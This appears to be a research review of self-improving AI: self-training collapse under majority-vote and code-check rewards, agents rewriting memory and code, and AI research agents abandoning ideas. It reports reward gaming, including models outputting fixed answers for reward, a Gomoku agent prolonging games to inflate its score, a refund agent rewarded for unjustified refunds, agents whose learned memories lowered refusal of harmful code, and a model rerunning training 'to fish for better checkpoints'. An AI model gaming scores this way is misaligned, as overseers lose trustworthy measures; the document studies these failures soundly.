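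Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem in 60% of its attempts and the right one in 40%. If training rewards the most common answer among 32 attempts, the wrong answer wins about 84% of the time, so training usually makes it more common. Once the model gives it in 70% of attempts, it wins more than 98% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

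This explains why such training often helps at first. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 of 100 problems. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 48%. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there, because the model no longer produces the right answers to the other 40 problems.

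But accuracy in this example never falls below its starting level, so something else must explain why the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained ended up answering 1 to everything. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when its attempts at hard problems disagree, it can easily gain reward by moving towards one fixed answer for everything.

Before it collapsed, that model had reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on the same problems with the true answers. The second model kept improving slowly after the first had peaked. On two other sets of training problems, training with majority voting matched training with true answers at its peak, although on one of them accuracy also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

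When the model collapsed on the original problems, the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped suddenly. The text before the fixed answer became nearly random, so its entropy was very high, and falling entropy would have been the wrong sign for a developer to watch for.

Self-training can disconnect a model's final answers from its reasoning without destroying its underlying ability. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, one about the amount of sucrose in a solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model worked out both correctly but gave 0 as its final answer to each, and both answers earned the full reward.

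Changes to majority voting can delay or perhaps prevent this decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that performance fell sharply when Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base were trained with ordinary majority voting, but stayed stable with a version that also used rephrased questions. Another method, CoVo, considers how consistently the reasoning steps support the final answer and how long competing answers remain plausible. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias but still tie the reward to the model's own distribution of answers. They would do little to correct a mistake that the model makes consistently under every wording.

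The early gains in accuracy don't prove that the votes taught the model anything. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points to evidence that models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, or appear to improve because their earlier training data included test problems. As of October 2026, the paper still calls it an open question when training without labels works.

### Collapse under an automatic code check

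If the model's own judgement were the only cause of collapse, an external reward should prevent it. Lin (*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, 2026) tested this on programming tasks, where a program ran each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. Most runs used REINFORCE, an older update rule that raises the probability of successful answers. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare each answer with the rest of its group.

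In one run, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200, although neither the task nor the reward had changed. Lin did this long run only once, to see the shape of the curve.

The main experiment chained ten shorter runs of 20 steps, each starting from weights from the previous run. It compared REINFORCE with GRPO and tested an early-stopping rule. The rule carried forward the best weights from each run and limited the next run to three steps more than the previous one had needed to reach its peak. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy after the tenth run.

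| Method | Final accuracy | 95% interval | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the result of plain REINFORCE. However, the untrained 7B model scored 25.0% on held-out Python problems, so none of these methods clearly improved the model. Combining early stopping with GRPO did not help on average because one of the three chains failed at the end. That chain reached 65% in its seventh run and about 33% in the next two, then fell from 35% to zero in the tenth.

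The average fall from the best step of a run to its last was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. GRPO did better mainly because it kept more of its gains between runs. Lin also found that the collapse typically began near step 17 of 20, and that on average 78% of the fall happened in a single step. A check at the end of the run would therefore come too late to prevent the collapse.

Some of this pattern may be noise. Even if true accuracy stayed constant, the best of 20 noisy scores would usually be higher than the last. If each step's score varied with a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap would be about 17 points. Such noise would also produce sudden drops. The long training run shows signs of it. The weights from step 150, which Lin calls collapsed, scored 41% when training restarted from them, compared with 31% for those from step 100. The low final scores of the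 five REINFORCE chains are harder to explain as noise.

Penalties for moving away from an earlier version of the model did not help. In three consecutive runs of 50 steps, the 7B model always peaked at 94% or higher. Without a penalty, the runs ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. They ended at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty, and at 0%, 6% and 0% with one that increased between runs. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new run to the damaged weights from the end of the last one. If so, tying each run to the original model might work better, as Zhou's anchoring of risky problems did in GRPO.

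The 3B model did worse overall, ending at 4.9% with REINFORCE, 6.8% with GRPO and 8.2% with early stopping. It reached 9.5% with a system that reviewed each run and then chose whether to keep, shorten or reject the next one, but this system made no clear difference at 7B. In a single short run, Gemma-3-4B, a model from another developer, rose from zero to 32.8% and fell back to zero.

These results are evidence that a correct outside reward isn't enough by itself to prevent collapse. Lin thinks that continued training narrowed the models around whatever patterns earned the reward and overwrote their broader programming ability, but the experiments did not measure this narrowing directly. Training with an outside check does not usually end in collapse. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on true answers kept improving. It had about 17,000 training problems, whereas Lin describes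 using 50 per run. Zhou's GRPO runs kept their gain in first-attempt accuracy through 1,000 updates. Lin's update rule and small set of problems may both have contributed to the collapse, as the engineering explanation would predict.

### A model that writes its own problems

Self-training can also dispense with human questions. In R-Zero, a well-known method, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. The most common of the solver's answers counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the problem earns a reward of

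r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

before a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. This keeps the problems challenging, but it also favours problems on which the majority vote is a poor guide to the truth.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. They tested the model on 500 separate mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

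| Round | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The variety of correct solutions began to fall one round before accuracy did. By round 15 the model had lost nearly half of that variety and about a third of its peak accuracy. Its ordinary performance had therefore declined, in addition to the loss of rare solutions that reinforcement learning with a correct reward can also cause.

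Wang and colleagues argue that such a loop should stop when its data no longer contain anything new. To measure this, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the problems and solutions from one round. They then compare how well it predicts the next round's text:

C<sub>t</sub> = (average surprise at round t) − (average surprise at round t−1).

Here "surprise" is the negative log-probability per token. If the small model fitted the earlier round perfectly, C<sub>t</sub> would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. Suppose a round contains 80% algebra and 20% geometry, and ignore all other differences. If the next round has the same mixture, C<sub>t</sub> is 0. If it has equal amounts of each, C<sub>t</sub> is 0.6 bits. If it has 90% algebra, C<sub>t</sub> is −0.2 bits, because the data have become more predictable.

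Their rule stops training once C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In six existing self-training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, C fell below that level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best result possible when choosing the stopping round from test results. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with Llama-3.1-8B and on programming problems. They claim the signal came six rounds before the decline in the 15-round experiment, but they date the decline from round 9, and accuracy had already dropped nearly five points by round 8.

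This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes stop a closed loop in time without access to correct answers. But the measure can be high for nonsense as well as for useful novelty. The model that answered 1 to everything also produced nearly random text, to which a small model trained on the previous round would have assigned very low probability. C could therefore have risen just as that model collapsed. The rule suits a loop that runs out of new material better than one in which the model learns a strange way to earn its reward.

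Stopping training also preserves only the gains made so far. When Wang and colleagues continued training with selected outside examples, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The best examples were new to the model and resembled problems it had got wrong. With 3,000 examples, choosing them this way worked clearly better than choosing at random, so the value of outside information depends on its content as well as its amount.

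### Losses outside the target

Training can also raise the score developers are watching while other abilities decline. In 2024, Wu and colleagues called this "self-improvement reversal". According to Lin's summary of their work, repeatedly training models on their own solutions or preferences raised accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The models improved more on easy problems than on hard ones.

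Lin defines a hidden regression as a case where the target ability improves but an ability that should be protected falls by more than a set amount. For example, if training raises Python accuracy by ten points and lowers C++ accuracy by eight, a developer who tests only Python will count the run as a success. If the next run starts from those weights, it also starts with the lower C++ accuracy.

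The paper's evidence for such losses is weak. The 7B model solved 17.8% of a set of C++ problems after three REINFORCE runs and 16.0% after five. Without a C++ score for the untrained model, these figures can't show whether training did any harm. Every model tested scored zero on prompts in languages other than English, so those scores can't show a loss either.

The same tests cast some doubt on the main result. On the new Python problems, the 7B model scored 41.5% after five REINFORCE runs, while an untrained 32B model scored 34.2%. On the earlier Python problems, the 7B model had scored 12.3% after five such runs and the 32B model 37.7%. Lin warns that the two sets aren't comparable, but such different results are still a reason for caution about how much ability the 7B model lost.

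### How much outside information is enough

In a real self-training experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped near the peak without using any outside information. A few correct answers make the decision of when to stop safer. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their problems, about 174, to find the peak. At 30% accuracy, a test of that size has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so it would easily reveal a fall of 20 points but not reliably a fall of two. It also doesn't measure abilities that the problems don't cover.

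Lasting improvement requires more, and the evidence on it is much less precise. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. They also conclude that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable source of such information, since a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. The code-check experiments suggest that this reliability is necessary for open-ended improvement but not sufficient. A sound checker keeps false proofs out of the training data, but it doesn't prevent an update from damaging the model in other ways.

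The amount of outside information needed probably can't be given as a single percentage, because that information serves different purposes. Original data preserve rare cases, correct answers in the reward direct training toward accuracy, and a separate test shows when to stop. The REINFORCE models declined even with an outside check on every answer, while a bell curve fitted to data that retain 100 real numbers stays stable even as their share approaches zero.

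None of these experiments varied the share of problems with a true check from none to all while keeping the model, update rule and amount of computation the same. Such an experiment would show whether checking 1% of answers prevents collapse or only delays it. It would need long runs and several repetitions, since one failed chain changed the result for GRPO with early stopping. Most of the models trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models might produce better votes or find more effective ways to exploit the voting.

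## Whether agents that rewrite their memory or code keep their gains

When an agent rewrites its memory, skills, workflow or program instead of its model's weights, every later version builds on the result, including any mistakes. But people can read such changes, so bad ones ought to be easier to undo than damage from weight training.

### How a bad lesson enters

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. If θ<sub>i</sub> stands for all four before task i, τ<sub>i</sub> for the record of what the agent did and r<sub>i</sub> for the feedback it received, then

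θ<sub>i+1</sub> = f(θ<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>).

Each update starts from the previous result, so a bad entry stays until a later update removes it. In one experiment, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older open model, handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. Its decline went roughly as follows:

1. A user asked for an unreasonable refund, and the agent granted it.
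2. The user gave the agent a high rating.
3. The agent's memory kept the exchange as a success.
4. The agent drew on that memory in later requests and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

The researchers tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The customer's rating was genuine and the stored record was accurate, so a search for false entries would have found nothing. The feedback measured only whether the customer was pleased, but the business also cared whether the refund was justified.

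### Skills that outlive their conditions

*Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, points out that a fixed library of skills preserves the standard its author used to judge each skill, while tasks, tools and models keep changing. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that wrote a tool for removing personal details from customer data, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. Such a tool is like an outdated fact in memory, except that the agent runs it instead of just reading it.

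Revising skills can help. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), teams of three agents shared a library that grew to about 133 skills per agent over 30 days. For 151 revisions, the agents called the skill both before and after the change. The share of failed calls fell from 31.3% to 7.3% overall, but it rose after 29 of these revisions. If agents tend to revise a skill just after a run of failures, part of the average improvement would have happened without any revision.

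### Skills that interfere with each other

Adding skills to an agent's library doesn't always improve its performance. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, cites a benchmark on which self-written skills lowered agents' success by 1.3 points on average. In *Selm* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on spreadsheet tasks stayed at 17.5% after the system added five skills. In the next round, the system added two more and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%, though it's unclear which of those changes helped.

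Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Artifact-to-Capability* how two sensible skills can fail together. They had agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash learn Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. One agent used Voyager, a well-known method that stores skills as code. It wrote a skill for building attacks and a script that first checked whether the opponent was about to win and blocked if so.

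The attacks often led to positions where both players could win on their next move. The script then blocked one of the opponent's two winning points instead of completing its own five, and the opponent won at the other. This happened in all 20 games against the strongest test opponent. When the researchers removed the attacking skill and changed nothing else, the agent won all 20. The games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they aren't 20 independent results, but the order of the script's checks fully explains the losses. Testing each skill separately would not have revealed the problem.

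### Summaries of summaries

Raw records of past tasks grow without limit, so many systems have a model condense them into general lessons and rewrite those lessons as new experience arrives. Each rewrite can lose details. If a detail has a 98% chance of being kept in each rewrite, it has only a 36% chance of remaining after fifty.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 grid puzzles it had already solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its memory after each. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. (The abstract describes a 54% failure rate, but the body gives 54% as the accuracy.) When the model wrote its memory from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. The loss therefore came from repeated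 piecemeal rewriting, not from wrong solutions or from using a memory. The researchers found that the model grouped unrelated problems together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. The table shows the agent's accuracy with four models from 2026.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
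|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores fell from their peaks, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. Each peak is the best of several measurements, so it's probably a little too high. If each score comes from 50 problems, as in the paper's other tests of this kind, GPT-5.5 ended only five problems below its score without memory. The strongest models released since have not been given this test.

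Keeping the raw records worked better than summarising them. Agents that could keep, delete or summarise their records mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. Agents that could not summarise at all did as well as those that could choose. These results support the engineering explanation, because GPT-5.4 lost accuracy even with correct solutions from outside, and storing them differently prevented the loss.

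### Edits kept because of a noisy score

An agent that edits its own program usually keeps an edit if the new version scores higher on a test. Suppose an agent solves 45% of tasks and an edit lowers this to 40%. If each version attempts 60 tasks and the results are independent, the worse version will score higher about 26% of the time. With 200 tasks, this will still happen about 14% of the time. Trying many edits and keeping the best makes the problem worse, because the edit with the best score is more likely to have been lucky.

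The Darwin Gödel Machine limits the damage from such mistakes by keeping old versions. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with coding tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

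1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code.
3. The new version attempts between 10 and 200 coding tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours versions with high scores and few children. To illustrate, give each version a weight of

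score / (1 + number of children).

A version that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.30. Every version still has some chance of being selected.

This is how the archive guards against local optima. On the row of ten heights, it would keep the jump to position 6 that the hill-climbing program rejects, and later steps could climb from there to the summit. Similarly, in the run on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, the new versions at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but the best agent of the run descended from them.

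The researchers ran 80 iterations, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits. They also evolved agents on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The table compares the first agent with the best later one.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Same agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Same agents, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
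| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The transfer between benchmarks is the best evidence that the gains were real, since a lucky score on SWE-bench would not double accuracy on Polyglot. A version that kept no archive and always edited its latest working agent made very little progress. Gains also levelled off quickly when the original agent made all the edits, so the improved agents were probably better at improving themselves.

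However, the system never discards its best version, so its best recorded score can't fall. The result shows that a search can recover from bad edits, but not that each new version keeps its parent's abilities. The agents also had no control over the archive or the selection rule, and every version's score came from human-built benchmarks. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the missing-observer explanation. It used only models from early 2025 or before.

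A version's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead judges each version by the performance of its whole line of descendants. Ban and colleagues report that its estimates had a correlation of 0.778 with the measured performance of descendants on 60 tasks, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimates.

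### A rising score and a weaker player

Ban and colleagues also built a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for Gomoku, in which the agent rewrote the code that chose its moves. They compared successive versions of the agent on 1,756 fixed positions, for which a separate program determined the right moves. The wins are out of 20 games against the strongest test opponent, and the last column is the score the system used during its own development.

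| Version | Right moves | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (start) | 48.7% | 20 | – |
| OB-1 | 78.6% | 0 | 150.4 |
| OB-2 | 70.7% | 15 | 275.2 |
| OB-3 | 70.5% | 19 | 347.0 |
| OB-5 | 64.6% | 9 | 357.8 |
| OB-6 | 63.0% | 0 | 312.6 |
| OB-7 | 63.0% | 0 | 312.6 |

Between P0 and OB-3, the agent learned to handle 522 new positions and lost the ability to handle 139 others. OB-5 then lost 103 positions and gained none, OB-6 lost another 29 and gained none, and OB-7 gained one. From OB-3 to OB-5, the score rose even though wins fell from 19 to 9.

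The scoring formula explains the rise. It gave 150 points for winning every game against the strongest opponent, plus one point for each move in the average game. An agent that won every game in 30 moves would earn 180 points from these two terms, while one that never won but dragged every game out to the 200-move limit would earn 200. OB-5 left 11 of its 20 games undecided at that limit. More test games would have made the score less noisy but would not have corrected this fault in the formula.

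This is a single run of one game, and the original Darwin Gödel Machine used a different rule for choosing parents. The starting version also won all 20 games, so it's debatable how much it could improve against this opponent. But the experiment shows the limits of an archive. OB-3 was still stored when the later versions declined, so the system could have gone back to it, but OB-3's score gave no reason to do so when OB-5 appeared.

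### When an ability appears and whether it lasts

A final score can't show whether an agent learned something and then lost it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces EvoPathBench, which tests the same ability before learning and after each of five updates. The tasks involve trading in markets that combine real and simulated data. At each checkpoint, the researchers freeze the agent's stored lessons or skills, give it tasks it can't learn from, and compare it with an agent that makes no updates. They also repeat the test with the stored material switched off to see whether the improvement depends on it.

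The best of nine methods, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 points on new tasks similar to the training ones and 0.54 on tasks with changed conditions. SkillOpt gained 0.76 on the first kind but lost 0.27 on the second. To measure retention, the researchers let each agent learn one kind of task for two updates and other kinds for three. If Y<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>5</sub> are its scores on the first kind after the second and fifth updates, the loss is

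L = max(0, Y<sub>2</sub> − Y<sub>5</sub>).

| Method | Tests with a loss | Average loss | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.46 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.67 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.80 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 0.26 | 2.36 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of runs, where it can be severe. But a lower score isn't always evidence of forgetting. The agent in the first row never updated anything, so it had nothing to forget, yet its score fell in nearly a quarter of the tests because results vary from run to run. Of the nine methods, only SkillOpt had a higher average loss than this agent. SkillX lost little partly because it had learned little.

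Separate scores for each ability are still useful, because an overall score can hide a gain in one and a loss in another. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory*, found that 80.5% of the revisions that failed to raise the overall score still improved at least one ability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 94% of such revisions would do so if the scores for five abilities moved up or down at random. Better evidence is that their method, which develops the abilities separately and then combines them, beat the best alternatives by 8 to 11 points on very long conversation histories.

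### Losses that nobody was scoring

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for unintended changes during self-improvement, and found them in all four parts of an agent. Self-training the model's weights lowered its safety scores.

- **Memory:** An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. With these in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.
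- **Workflow:** An automatic search improved how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct organised its programming work. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to prefer the most detailed one, even when the detail made the code more harmful.
- **Tools:** Eight models wrote a tool for one task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely.

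The results for memory and workflow are clear evidence of decline, because the researchers measured the same agent before and after. The result for tools is less clear, since a model that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

Simple instructions recovered only part of the loss. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. However, according to Lin and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Mao and colleagues, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found that unsafe rules can outlast the tasks in which agents learned them.

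### Archives, rollback and regression tests

An archive preserves old versions, rollback restores one of them, and a regression test checks whether a new version can still do what the old one could. OB-5 shows that an archive alone is not enough, because the system must also recognise that it should return to an earlier version.

A good regression test compares two versions on the same tasks. If an edit fixes b tasks and breaks c, only those b + c tasks distinguish the versions. If the edit made no real difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance of at least b fixes is

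P = Σ<sub>k=b</sub><sup>b+c</sup> C(b+c, k) / 2<sup>b+c</sup>,

where C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from b+c. Nine fixes and three breaks give P of about 7%, so even that result could easily be luck. SAGE, a method that Ban and colleagues describe, accepts or rejects edits with a test of this kind. It would have rejected OB-5, which fixed no positions and broke 103. But a test on those positions alone would also have favoured OB-1, which chose the right move most often and lost all 20 games. The test needs to include complete games as well.

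In EvoPathBench, requiring edits to pass extra checks cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The extra checks didn't improve predictions of which edits would work on new tasks, and mostly reduced the number of edits accepted. Even so, agents with the checks did better on new tasks and forgot less.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability. Restoring an old file is easy, but a deleted lesson may survive in summaries written from it, and restoring the file doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already paid.

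Regression tests can also protect behaviour that has become wrong. EvoPathBench includes runs in which a market rule reverses after the third update, and none of the nine methods showed a statistically reliable ability to adapt. An agent that dropped the old rule would fail a test written before the reversal. *Skill-V* (2026) proposes checking stored skills against the results of new tasks, which would help if those results reflect the change. Otherwise, someone outside the system has to remove the old test, as the missing-observer explanation implies.

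### How long a run would have to be

If each update has a probability h of storing something seriously harmful, the number of updates needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h).

If the chance of a harmful event at each update (h) is 5%, a test needs 59 updates to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If h is 1%, it needs 299. A run of five updates, as in EvoPathBench, would reveal such an event 23% of the time at h = 5% and only 5% of the time at h = 1%. EvoPathBench makes up for this with 1,800 separate runs, which can catch harm that could occur at any update, but not harm that develops only when the memory is large or after many versions.

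The longer experiments suggest that such harm can appear late. The refund agent collapsed at round 60. In one set of simulated science tasks, the memory of an agent using GPT-5.4 mini was most useful after about 20 steps and became steadily less useful up to step 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations show that an archive helps a search recover, but are therefore too few to rule out rare or slow damage. A more convincing test would include several runs of at least 300 updates each, change some of the rules partway through, and prevent the agent from seeing or editing the tests.

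## Why research agents stay with failing approaches

An agent that edits its own code can rerun its tests, but a research project seldom has a test that shows whether an approach has failed, so somebody has to decide to abandon it. That decision is hard because small changes usually improve the current draft a little, while starting again means having no draft for a while, and so the project can get stuck at a local optimum.

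### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

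One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the tabular data given to a prediction model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for GPUs, and open web access. It could also delegate work to subagents, which start with an empty context.

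The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, so engineering was not the problem. Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

### Dropping ideas on weak evidence

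Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it saw some positive results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with over 100 hours left. It then changed the goal, arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

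Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents had rejected their ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. Bayes' rule shows how little such a test can prove. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

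0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%.

If six independent ideas each fail such a test, there is still an 81% chance that at least one of them is right. If the experiments detected a real effect 90% of the time, each failed idea would have only about a 4% chance of being right, and the chance that at least one is right would fall to 23%. The detector agent needed results from experiments this sensitive before it could reasonably give up on all six ideas.

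### Adding caveats instead of starting again

The agents were warned repeatedly that their papers were weak. Each could send its draft to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor ones.

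The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each caveat probably made the draft more accurate, but none could turn it into a good paper. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents could have started again by giving the question to a subagent that hadn't seen any of the failed work. But they rarely used subagents this way, and they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The personas agent came closest to starting again, after Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day (the six days include this extension). It spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and then finished its paper.

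If a proper attempt takes 30 hours and has a 20% chance of success, an agent that restarts with 110 hours left can make three attempts, with a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. These figures are invented, but the alternative to restarting was to keep polishing a paper that the agent's own reviewer kept rejecting.

The reviews were negative throughout, so this isn't frame lock-in, in which a system keeps doing well on a measure that has stopped being the right one. The agents made poor use of the reviews, which counts against a simple version of the missing-observer explanation, in which a little outside information is enough. However, the reviews came from other language models, and Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

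### How a record of failures can mislead

The six rejected ideas suggest why records of earlier failures can both speed up and confine a research agent, as in the study that Chen, Wang and Qu cite. A note that an idea failed saves the next agent from repeating the experiment. But if the note omits how small the experiment was, the next agent may treat a 24% chance as zero.

A record also describes the problem as the first agent understood it. This could help a weak agent by giving it a ready-made plan, but hold back a strong one that would have started somewhere better. Recording the sample size and the smallest effect the experiment could have detected would reduce the first problem. Developers could address the second by letting some agents start without the record.

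### A second model, and the limits of the study

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Whenever the agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review of its paper. This agent used real data whose character had changed, which the first had mostly failed to do, but it too ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen solution on a larger scale. An agent can therefore fail in this way even when it spends its whole budget.

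Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into their early beliefs.

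### Rediscovering a training method

The research organisation Epoch AI ran a related test in which agents could measure their progress. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

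On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. (Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected Epoch's result too.)

When the two models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. This can make a useless method appear to work, which hides the reason to abandon it.

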